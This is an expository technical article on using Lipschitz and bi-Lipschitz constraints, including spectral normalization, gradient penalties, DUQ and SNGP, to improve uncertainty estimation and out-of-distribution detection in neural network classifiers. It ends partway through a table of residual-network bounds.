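# Lipschitz and bi-Lipschitz constraints for uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection

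## Distance, smoothness and confidence in neural networks

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a neural network's output can change for a given change in its input. A bi-Lipschitz constraint also sets a minimum change, so inputs that are far apart cannot have nearly identical representations inside the network. Since about 2020, researchers have used both to make classifiers less confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as one of the ten digits, sometimes with high confidence. In a medical or driving system, an OOD input should go to a person instead.

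The best known of the other remedies is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call ensembles the gold standard, but each network adds computation in both training and use. Lipschitz bounds appear mostly in deterministic uncertainty methods, which estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network with fixed weights. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods as top-tier for OOD detection with little computation.

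### What a classifier's confidence measures

A typical classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a vector of numbers z, its features. The output layer holds one weight vector w for each class and computes the class's score, the logit, as the dot product of w and z. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

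With two classes and no constant offsets, the confidence in class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂)·z)). The decision boundary is the set of points where the two logits are equal, and (w₁ − w₂)·z is the signed distance from z to that boundary times the length of w₁ − w₂. For fixed weights, the confidence therefore depends only on the signed distance to the boundary. The training data affect it only through the weights, so a feature vector a thousand units from every training example still gets a confidence near 1 if it lies far enough on the class 1 side.

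*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about classifiers with any number of classes. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) quantifies it for one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Any input whose features lie at least 5.07 units from the decision boundaries gets a confidence of at least 90 percent, and any input within 0.42 units gets at most 60 percent. Both bounds hold inside and outside the region that the training data span.

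The effect is easy to see on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained a softmax network on it and found that the network was certain everywhere except in a strip along the decision boundary, even far from the crescents. Averaging the predictions of several networks does not necessarily help. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a deep ensemble, which they attributed to its members being too similar.

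Softmax confidence can still help to spot unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that it scored between 75 and 99 percent at OOD detection on common image benchmarks, where guessing scores 50. Methods designed for OOD detection typically added only 1 to 5 points. The paper's explanation fits the geometry above. In trained networks the offsets are small, so the class boundaries all pass close to the origin of feature space. The network's filters respond weakly to patterns that did not occur in training, so a strange image tends to produce a short feature vector, which lies near the origin and therefore near the boundaries.

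Pearce and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white images of digits, 9 pixels by 9, and ran about 100 million random patterns through it. The patterns that got the highest confidence all looked somewhat like digits. The researchers accept an earlier proof that magnifying an input far enough drives the confidence of a common type of network towards certainty, but they doubt that this matters much for images, because pixels have a limited range. On this evidence, softmax confidence tends to drop on strange images as a side effect of training, but the drop isn't guaranteed for any particular input.

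### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of score

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio et al., 2023) gives the example of noise in a sensor reading. Another example is a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A digit classifier should have high epistemic uncertainty about a picture of a shirt. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) turns this into a usable criterion by requiring that epistemic uncertainty about an input go down once that input is added to the training set.

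Distance to a decision boundary is a fair measure of ambiguity between known classes but, by this criterion, a poor measure of missing data. Gillis and Trappenberg stress, however, that the division between ambiguity and missing data is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, a digit that is ambiguous in a blurred scan may be clear in a sharp one.

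Researchers also judge uncertainty estimates in two ways that are easy to run together. One is OOD detection: give the model a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and see whether its uncertainty score separates them. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (AUROC measures any ranking of positive cases above negative ones; here the OOD inputs are the positives.)

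The other is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is right on 70 percent of the inputs to which it assigns 90 percent confidence, it is off by 20 points at that level. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the size of this gap over the confidence levels that the model actually produces:

ECE = E[ |P(prediction correct | confidence = p) − p| ]

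In practice researchers sort predictions into confidence bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each.

A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and fail on the other. Liu and colleagues mention a predictor that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each a probability of 10 percent and is right 10 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero. Because its confidence is the same for every input, its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.5. Conversely, a classifier whose confidence is 99 percent on every familiar input and 98 percent on every OOD input has an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but it assigns 98 percent to answers that cannot be right. Good detection results are therefore not evidence of calibration, and Pearce and colleagues say explicitly that their results have no bearing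 on it.

### Distance in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal random variables, and a kernel gives the correlation between the values at two inputs. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs, so the function's values are nearly equal at close inputs and almost independent at distant ones.

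Before any data arrive, take the variance to be 1 everywhere. Afterwards, the variance at a test input is 1 − kᵀVk. Here k lists the correlations between the test input and each training point, and V is a matrix that depends only on the training points and the assumed noise. With a single training point and no noise, V is just the number 1 and k is exp(−d²/2), so the variance is

1 − exp(−d²).

The variance is 0 at the training point, about 0.22 at distance 0.5, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Beyond that it is practically 1, the value for total ignorance. The length scale sets the unit of distance, so with a length scale of 10, the same variances occur at distances 5, 10 and 20. The model also meets the criterion for epistemic uncertainty, because adding a noise-free training point at distance 2 reduces the variance there from 0.98 to 0.

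Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the input's average distance to the training examples. Using the average is a little awkward. If the training points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the empty centre is at average distance 1 from them, while a point on the circle is at about 1.27, so the centre counts as closer to the training data than the training points themselves. The variance of a Gaussian process is higher at the centre than on the circle when the circle is large compared with the length scale, because distant training points hardly affect it. The term is more useful in its looser sense, that uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data.

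Running a Gaussian process directly on images has two problems. The exact computation grows with the cube of the number of training points, though approximations can deal with that. The more serious problem, as van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) explain, is that distance between raw pixels means little. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel space, even though it still shows the same thing. The usual solution is to extract features with a neural network and place the Gaussian process on top of them. Its variance then measures distance between features, so it can't reflect any differences between images that the network has discarded.

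### Lipschitz constants and the spectral norm

How the extractor treats distances is thus the crux, and the Lipschitz constant is a first handle on it. For a function f it is the largest value of

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

over all pairs of distinct inputs u and v, or in plain words the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. (If there is no largest value, take the smallest number that no ratio exceeds.) ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. In their review of the subject, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give softmax a constant of 1/2, correcting a value of 1 from earlier work. Not every component has one. Standard self-attention, the operation at the heart of transformers, has no finite constant over all inputs, because its bound grows with the size of the input and the length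 of the sequence.

For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. When functions are composed, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the composition. A residual block adds a learned correction g(x) to its input x, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g.

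Such bounds can be very loose. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.01, and the next does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every distance by a factor of 100. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

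The spectral norm of a single layer is much easier to get. Power iteration estimates it with a few multiplications:

1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. Multiply v by W and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new u.
4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate, and go back to step 2 for a better one.

Each round multiplies u's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For example, if a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and u starts with equal components along both, the first three estimates of the largest singular value are 1.84, 1.99 and 2.00, and the true value is 2.

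In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in a training method called spectral normalization. It divides each layer's weights by their estimated norm at every training step, which sets the norm to 1, up to the error of the estimate. They wanted to stabilize the training of image generators, not to estimate uncertainty. Because the weights change little between steps, they kept u from one step to the next and found that one round per step was enough. The layer norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. In work on uncertainty, the name usually refers to a looser version, which rescales the weights only as far as needed to keep the estimated norm at or below a chosen coefficient.

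The vectors u and v have length 1, so uᵀWv can never exceed the true spectral norm. Any error therefore leaves the real norm above the intended limit, so the limit is not guaranteed. The iteration can also get stuck. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) describes how, in batch-normalization layers (which rescale each feature separately), u can settle on a single coordinate and stay there however much the weights change. The paper's fix was to add a little noise to u at every step. For convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, Miyato and colleagues flattened each filter bank into an ordinary matrix, whose norm only approximates that of the convolution.

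### Feature collapse

Even if every layer obeys its Lipschitz limit, the features need not keep familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues gave the name feature collapse to the mapping of OOD inputs onto features typical of the training data. Their 2021 paper illustrates this with training data in two round clusters in the plane and a grid of unrelated points passed through the same network. An unconstrained extractor squeezed the whole plane onto a line and moved a marked point that had been far from both clusters onto one of them. A Gaussian process on those features could not distinguish that point from a training example.

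Ordinary training does little to discourage feature collapse, and accuracy does not reveal it. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that classify the two-moons dataset equally well, although only one has collapsed features.

In an example from the 2020 paper, an input has two coordinates, each typically within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second coordinate, so it gives (1, 1000) the same output as (1, 0). This is a problem if the second coordinate is a medical measurement, because 1000 is an alarming value that somebody should look at, but it is correct if the coordinate is the temperature on some distant planet. We can't tell from the labels which case applies. Requiring the network to be sensitive to every change in the input therefore adds an assumption, and it may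 reduce accuracy where the change is irrelevant.

A simple map illustrates the collapse. Let the extractor send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.01·x₂), and let the only training point be the origin. The map never stretches a distance, and it preserves distances along the first axis, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The point (0, 10) lies 10 units from the training point, and a Gaussian process on the raw inputs would give it a variance of 1 − exp(−100), which is almost exactly 1. The extractor moves the point to (0, 0.1), where the variance is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 0.01. The variance is therefore low for an input far from the training data, even though the extractor satisfies the smoothness constraint. In the extreme case, a function that gives the same output for every input satisfies any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

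A lower bound is what rules this out. A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants L₁ and L₂, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that for every pair of inputs

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′).

The upper bound is also necessary. If the 0.01 in the example were 100, a harmless disturbance of 0.02 in the second coordinate would become a distance of 2, which would raise the variance to 0.98 and cause a false alarm. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the lower-bound requirement sensitivity and the upper-bound requirement smoothness.

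The size of the constants matters as much as their existence. The map in the example collapses even though it is bi-Lipschitz, with L₁ = 0.01 and L₂ = 1. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a smaller Lipschitz constant L₂ makes collapse worse because it packs the features more closely around their mean. This seems right for a fixed length scale. If the length scale shrinks along with the features, uniform shrinkage does no harm, and the problem is instead that the map may shrink some directions more than others. The ratio L₂/L₁, which is 100 in the example, limits this unevenness.

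*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a bi-Lipschitz constraint presupposes a fixed distance measure d, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Liu and colleagues want a measure that reflects meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in sense. Spectral norms, however, concern Euclidean distance between vectors of numbers. A network could preserve that distance and still assign more uncertainty to a shifted photograph of a cat than to a clear photograph of an animal absent from its training data.

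Pearce and colleagues estimated how much collapse contributes to poor OOD detection in real networks. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax uncertainty reached an average AUROC of 88.4 percent, and a score based on the density of the training features reached 92.6 percent. They therefore attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall from a perfect score to softmax and the remaining 7.4 to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. The second figure is probably too high, since it also includes any failure of their density estimate, but it suggests that a better output layer alone would not be enough. In a separate test on other datasets, a network pretrained on a large general image collection showed almost no overlap, and Pearce and colleagues considered richer features of this sort a more promising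 remedy than constraints on the mapping.

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether bi-Lipschitz constraints, which can be enforced only approximately in large networks, make uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs. They should also measure how much of any improvement comes from the constraint and how much from the distance-based output that usually accompanies it.

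## Class centroids with a gradient penalty: DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) in 2020. It combines a distance-based output with a penalty meant to prevent feature collapse. They also trained versions without the penalty, so their results show roughly how much each part contributes.

DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one reference point, called a centroid, for each class. The model assigns an input to a class with low uncertainty when the input's features lie near that class's centroid, and treats inputs far from every centroid as unfamiliar. Such models are called radial basis function networks. Researchers combined them with convolutional networks in 1998 but soon abandoned them for softmax, because the centroids were unstable during training and the gradients used to update the weights shrank to almost nothing.

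### Scores, loss and centroids

For each class c, DUQ multiplies the features f(x) by a learned matrix W_c and compares the result with the centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers. The score for the class is

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ),

where σ is the length scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. In the image experiments σ was 0.1. If the coordinates of W_c f(x) are off by 0.1 (as a root mean square), the score is 0.61. At 0.2 it is 0.14, and at 0.3 it is 0.01.

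DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest centroid. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty as 1 minus the highest score, which ranks inputs in the same order. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not add up to 1, so they can all be close to zero, which means that no known class fits the input.

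Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ].

For the correct class, −log K_c is the squared distance to the centroid divided by 2nσ². The pull towards the centroid therefore gets stronger with distance, which solves the vanishing gradient problem. The other term pushes features away from the wrong centroids and has almost no effect once the features are far from them.

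Gradient descent adjusts the network and the matrices, but the centroids follow a moving average. After each batch of training examples, DUQ makes three updates for every class:

1. Multiply the running count N_c by γ and add (1 − γ) times the number of examples of class c in the batch.
2. Multiply the running sum m_c by γ and add (1 − γ) times the sum of W_c f(x) over those examples.
3. Set the centroid e_c to m_c / N_c.

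The image experiments used γ = 0.999. A batch's influence then takes about 690 further batches to halve, so one odd batch hardly moves a centroid. The loss would still keep pushing the centroids apart, so DUQ penalizes large weights to prevent this.

The score can be low either because an input is ambiguous or because the training data has few inputs like it. If an input belongs to either of two classes equally often, the loss is lowest when both scores are 0.5. An unfamiliar input at a moderate distance from a single centroid can also have 0.5 as its highest score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to tell these cases apart.

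### The two-sided gradient penalty

The loss so far gives the network no reason to keep OOD inputs away from the centroids. DUQ therefore adds a penalty on the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )².

The length of this gradient is the slope of the summed scores in the steepest direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This two-sided penalty is zero when the slope is 1 and positive otherwise. A one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), penalizes only slopes above 1. With λ = 1, a slope of 2 gives a two-sided penalty of 9 and a one-sided penalty of 3. A slope of 0 gives a two-sided penalty of 1 but a one-sided penalty of 0, so a constant function has a one-sided penalty of zero everywhere.

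Penalties on input gradients go back to 1992, but researchers had used them in classifiers to shrink the gradient, for better generalization or robustness. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also wanted to increase the gradient where it was too small, and they took the two-sided penalty from work on image generators.

They compared the versions on the two-moons data, using 1,000 training points and a three-layer network with 20 units per layer. With the two-sided penalty, the network's certainty was high on the crescents and low elsewhere, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, certainty was high even far from the data, and the one-sided penalty brought no improvement. In both cases, blobs of high certainty extended from the crescents into empty regions. This fits the formula, since the one-sided penalty limits how fast the scores can fall as an input leaves the crescents but does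 not require them to fall.

### What the penalty leaves free

The two-sided penalty does not strictly require this either. By the chain rule, the gradient of the summed scores is

−(1/(nσ²)) · Jᵀ Σ_c K_c W_cᵀ (W_c f(x) − e_c),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. However many features there are, the result is a single vector. A small step at right angles to it leaves the summed scores unchanged, to a first approximation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the penalty controls the slope in one direction and sets no minimum in the other 3,071. The extractor could flatten all of those and still incur no penalty. A bi-Lipschitz lower bound would rule this out in every direction.

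The penalty applies at the training inputs, so it does not directly constrain the model far from them. It also applies to the sum of the class scores, where changes can cancel. Between two centroids, one score can rise as fast as the other falls, leaving the sum with zero slope even though the features are changing.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues justify the penalty empirically. They call their explanation of why it works "speculative", note that the penalty has no effect in the orthogonal directions, and accept that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

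A possible reason is that the penalty opposes the classification loss at the centroids. The classification loss pulls each training example towards its class centroid. An example exactly on its centroid has a slope of zero, because its score is at a maximum there, so it receives almost the full penalty λ. The penalty may therefore work partly by preventing the network from compressing each class into a single point, so that the features keep more of the variation between images. The experiments do not test this explanation.

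More direct constraints did worse in practice. The DUQ paper also tried penalizing the gradients of the features themselves, or of each score separately. Calculating these gradients exactly takes a lot of computation, so they were estimated with random projections, which worked on the two moons dataset but not consistently on images. A reversible extractor, which cannot map two inputs to the same features, also gave strong results on two moons. On larger datasets, it used too much memory and did not achieve both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

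### Should an irrelevant variable count?

Even a perfect lower bound would not determine which input changes should matter. The 2020 paper illustrates this problem with an example that has two features, x₁ and x₂, where the label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. Both features come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the test input (1, 1000) has an x₂ value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

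A network whose output does not depend on x₂ cannot detect this, and DUQ's penalty does not necessarily prevent such a solution. Even when x₂ has no influence, the penalty is zero wherever the summed scores have a slope of 1 along x₁.

The labels don't determine whether the point should count as OOD, since that depends on what x₂ measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer the decision of a generative model, which would flag the point because it learns the distribution of the inputs. They concede that flagging it is wrong if x₂ is truly irrelevant.

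Flagging every abnormal value also causes more false alarms as the number of variables grows. With 100 independent normal variables, about 24 percent of ordinary inputs have at least one value more than three standard deviations from its mean. The paper recommends designing the network to ignore differences known to be irrelevant, as convolutional networks do for shifts of an image. This seems right, but somebody has to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Using a constraint based on Euclidean distance is also such a decision, since it gives every pixel the same importance.

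### Results on images

DUQ was tested on two pairs of datasets with a reputation for being difficult. In the first, the network learns to classify FashionMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the OOD images are handwritten digits from MNIST. In the second, it learns to classify CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and the OOD images are house numbers from SVHN.

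| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | AUROC, MNIST as OOD | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 92.4% | 0.843 | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| Deep ensemble (AUROC for 5 networks) | 93.6% | 0.861 | 95.2% | 0.933 |
| DUQ without penalty | 92.4% | 0.948 | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ with two-sided penalty | 92.4% | 0.955 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio from generative models | – | 0.994 | – | 0.930 |

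The two pairs differ in whether the centroids or the penalty account for most of the improvement. On clothing and digits, the centroids raise the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.948. The penalty adds only 0.007, about one standard deviation across five runs, even at its best weight, λ = 0.05. With λ at 0.5 or 1, the AUROC was about 0.93, lower than without the penalty.

On CIFAR-10, the centroids alone give a lower AUROC than softmax. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.5 raises the AUROC by 0.066 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs vary more within a class, which makes the network more likely to map different images to the same centroid. With the penalty, DUQ's AUROC is 0.021 higher than softmax's and about the same as a five-network ensemble's, given a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs. An ensemble of 15 networks reached 0.942.

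The weight λ is hard to choose. It can't be chosen by accuracy, because the penalty tends to lower accuracy, and tuning it on the OOD test images would invalidate the test. For the clothing experiment, the DUQ paper tunes λ on a third dataset, NotMNIST. For CIFAR-10, it picks the λ whose uncertainty best separates correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 validation images. The second method is more useful in practice because it needs no OOD data, and no stand-in dataset exists for, say, brain scans that show a new disease.

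They also ran a test closer to real use. They mixed familiar and OOD test images, discarded the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every answer on an OOD image as wrong. DUQ beat the ensemble on clothing and digits, even though the ensemble was the more accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two were about equal.

DUQ took about as long to train as an ensemble of five softmax networks, but was about four times faster in use. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds for DUQ with the gradient penalty and 27 without it, compared with 21 for one softmax network and 105 for the ensemble. In use, DUQ was 25 percent slower than one softmax network. Gillis and Trappenberg consider deterministic methods like DUQ attractive where response time is critical, but note that such methods cannot represent several distinct explanations of the same data, as an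 ensemble can.

### Failures on larger datasets

DUQ proved hard to train beyond ten classes. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) tried it with a larger network on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), but training did not converge to a model of reasonable quality. They attributed the failure to the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization.

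Training was still difficult after the replacement because the length scale, the learning rate and the momentum γ had to be in balance. The researchers therefore first trained DUQ on top of a pretrained extractor. With careful tuning, they later trained the whole network, which improved every result. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.887, compared with 0.797 for softmax confidence and 0.829 for an ensemble of five. However, DUQ's standard deviation over three runs was 0.063, and two density-based detectors reached 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.016.

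The ImageNet results were mixed. On ImageNet-O, which contains classes that ImageNet lacks, this version of DUQ scored 0.714, far above softmax confidence at 0.282. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's own classes, it scored 0.733, below softmax at 0.804. The problem of irrelevant variables comes up again with ImageNet-R, since a drawing of a known object is unfamiliar in style but not in class.

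These experiments show that DUQ can be trained on large datasets with spectral normalization. They can't show that DUQ detects OOD inputs better with spectral normalization than with the gradient penalty, because there was no working version with the penalty to compare against.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* also reports that DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100 and on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. It gives a different explanation, that the moving-average centroids become too noisy with 100 classes and only 600 images of each. A batch of 128 images contains on average 12.8 from each CIFAR-10 class but only 1.28 from each CIFAR-100 class.

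That paper's appendix contains evidence that the penalty is not the sole cause. The researchers chose λ by validation loss, which selected λ = 0 on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, so their DUQ had no gradient penalty on those datasets. If λ was also 0 on CIFAR-100, the penalty cannot explain the failure there. A large number of classes does not always prevent training either, since Kotelevskii and colleagues eventually trained DUQ on 1,000 classes. The most likely explanation is that DUQ is sensitive to several settings at once.

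Because that paper set λ = 0, its scores for DUQ also reflect the centroids without the gradient penalty. This applies to its finding that DUQ ranked right and wrong answers slightly worse than softmax on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC of 0.843 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues got without the penalty, which confirms their result for the centroids alone but is no evidence against the full method. An experiment on rotated digits, in which the researchers did vary λ, is more damaging. The uncertainty separated right from wrong answers less well as the penalty grew stronger, with a correlation of −0.83.

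Another result casts further doubt on whether DUQ's score measures lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021) varied the size of the training set on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that most methods became more confident with more data, but DUQ and one other method became less confident.

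Within a year of introducing DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed another method that also aims for a bi-Lipschitz extractor but replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalization and residual connections. In their 2021 paper, they describe the penalty as only a soft constraint that is slow to compute and difficult to optimize, with results that depend on its weight in the loss. They add that DUQ's one-versus-rest loss cannot be extended to regression, the prediction of continuous quantities.

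## Spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output: SNGP

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already paired spectral normalization with residual connections, in a method called the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary residual network. It applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers, which is meant to keep distant inputs apart in feature space, and it replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that the variance grows with distance between features. In 2022, Liu and colleagues published an extended version that revised parts of the theory and repeated the image experiments, with rather different results about which of the two changes matters.

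### The worst-case argument

Suppose a model receives inputs from both inside and outside its training domain. It has learned the class probabilities inside the domain, but the labels outside it could follow any rule. Liu and colleagues choose the predictions that minimize the worst-case error over all possible rules.

They need an error measure that only the true probabilities minimize. ECE won't do, since a model that ignores its input can have an ECE of zero. The Brier score will. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If class j is correct, the score is

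1 − 2p_j + Σ_k p_k².

The expected score is a weighted sum of the score inside the domain and the score outside it, so the model can choose its predictions in each region separately. Inside the domain, it should use what it has learned. Outside it, we can imagine an adversary who sees the prediction and then picks the class with the lowest predicted probability as the correct one, because that makes the score largest.

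A uniform prediction over K classes scores 1 − 1/K whatever the adversary does. Any other prediction gives some class less than 1/K and has a sum of squares above 1/K, so its worst-case score is higher. With ten classes, the uniform prediction scores 0.9. A prediction of 99 percent for one class, with the remainder spread evenly, scores 1.98 in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of scores that includes the logarithmic one, and they write the solution as

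p(y | x) = p(y | x, inside) · P(inside) + (1/K) · P(outside).

In other words, trust the model inside the training domain and predict uniformly outside it.

The proof treats the two regions separately, so it assumes that each input is definitely inside or outside the domain, although the formula appears to cover uncertain cases too. Suppose there are ten classes and an input has a 50 percent chance of being inside the domain, where it would certainly belong to class 1. The formula gives class 1 a probability of 0.55, but the exact worst-case answer is 0.5, because an adversary would never choose class 1 outside the domain. With two classes, the formula gives 0.75 and the exact answer is still 0.5. For borderline inputs, the formula's probabilities are therefore a little too high, but this doesn't affect the general lesson.

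Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates, but their argument shows only that a model needs the probability that an input belongs to the training domain. Distance to the training data is just one way to estimate that probability.

The uniform prediction also depends on the adversary. In a footnote, the 2022 paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. The classifier has a truck class, so favouring "truck" is sensible. The worst case is more relevant to a cancer model, where the true disease might need a completely different treatment from the predicted one.

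### A definition that Gaussian processes do not meet

In 2020, Liu and colleagues called a model distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the mean squared distance from the input to the training data. They gave the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the classic example. Under Euclidean distance it isn't one. If μ is the mean of the training data, then

E‖x − x′‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + E‖x′ − μ‖².

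The last term is the same for every input x, so the mean squared distance depends only on how far x is from μ.

For example, if half the training points are at −5 on a line and the other half are at 5, the mean squared distance to them is 25 at the midpoint and 50 at the training points. By this measure, the midpoint is closer to the data than the training points are. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and no noise has a variance of almost 1 at the midpoint and 0 at the training points, and its variance rises to 1 again beyond them. The variance therefore falls and then rises as the mean squared distance grows, so it is not a monotonic function of that distance.

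The 2022 definition uses the average distance without squaring it, but the earlier example of training points on a circle shows that the problem remains. In the current example, the average distance is 5 at every point between −5 and 5, while the variance of the Gaussian process ranges from 0 to almost 1.

Distance to the nearest training point would be a more natural choice, but it doesn't determine the variance either. With training points at −1 and 1, the variance is 0.35 at 0 and 0.63 at 2, although both inputs are one unit from the nearest training point. However, the variance does approach its maximum as an input moves far from every training point. SNGP needs only this weaker property, so the faulty definition hardly affects the method.

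### How much distance a residual network preserves

To limit feature collapse, Liu and colleagues rely on a known result about residual blocks, which compute h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. Because x − x′ equals h(x) − h(x′) minus g(x) − g(x′), the triangle inequality gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + α‖x − x′‖.

Subtracting α‖x − x′‖ from both sides gives a lower bound of (1 − α)‖x − x′‖ on the distance between the outputs. The triangle inequality applied to x + g(x) directly gives an upper bound of (1 + α)‖x − x′‖. In a chain of n blocks the factors multiply, so

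(1 − α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖,

where h now stands for the whole chain. This is a bi-Lipschitz bound, but it loosens quickly with depth. For 12 blocks, the depth of the network in the paper's toy experiments, the constants are as follows.

| α | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | about 530,000 |
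| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | about 2,200 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

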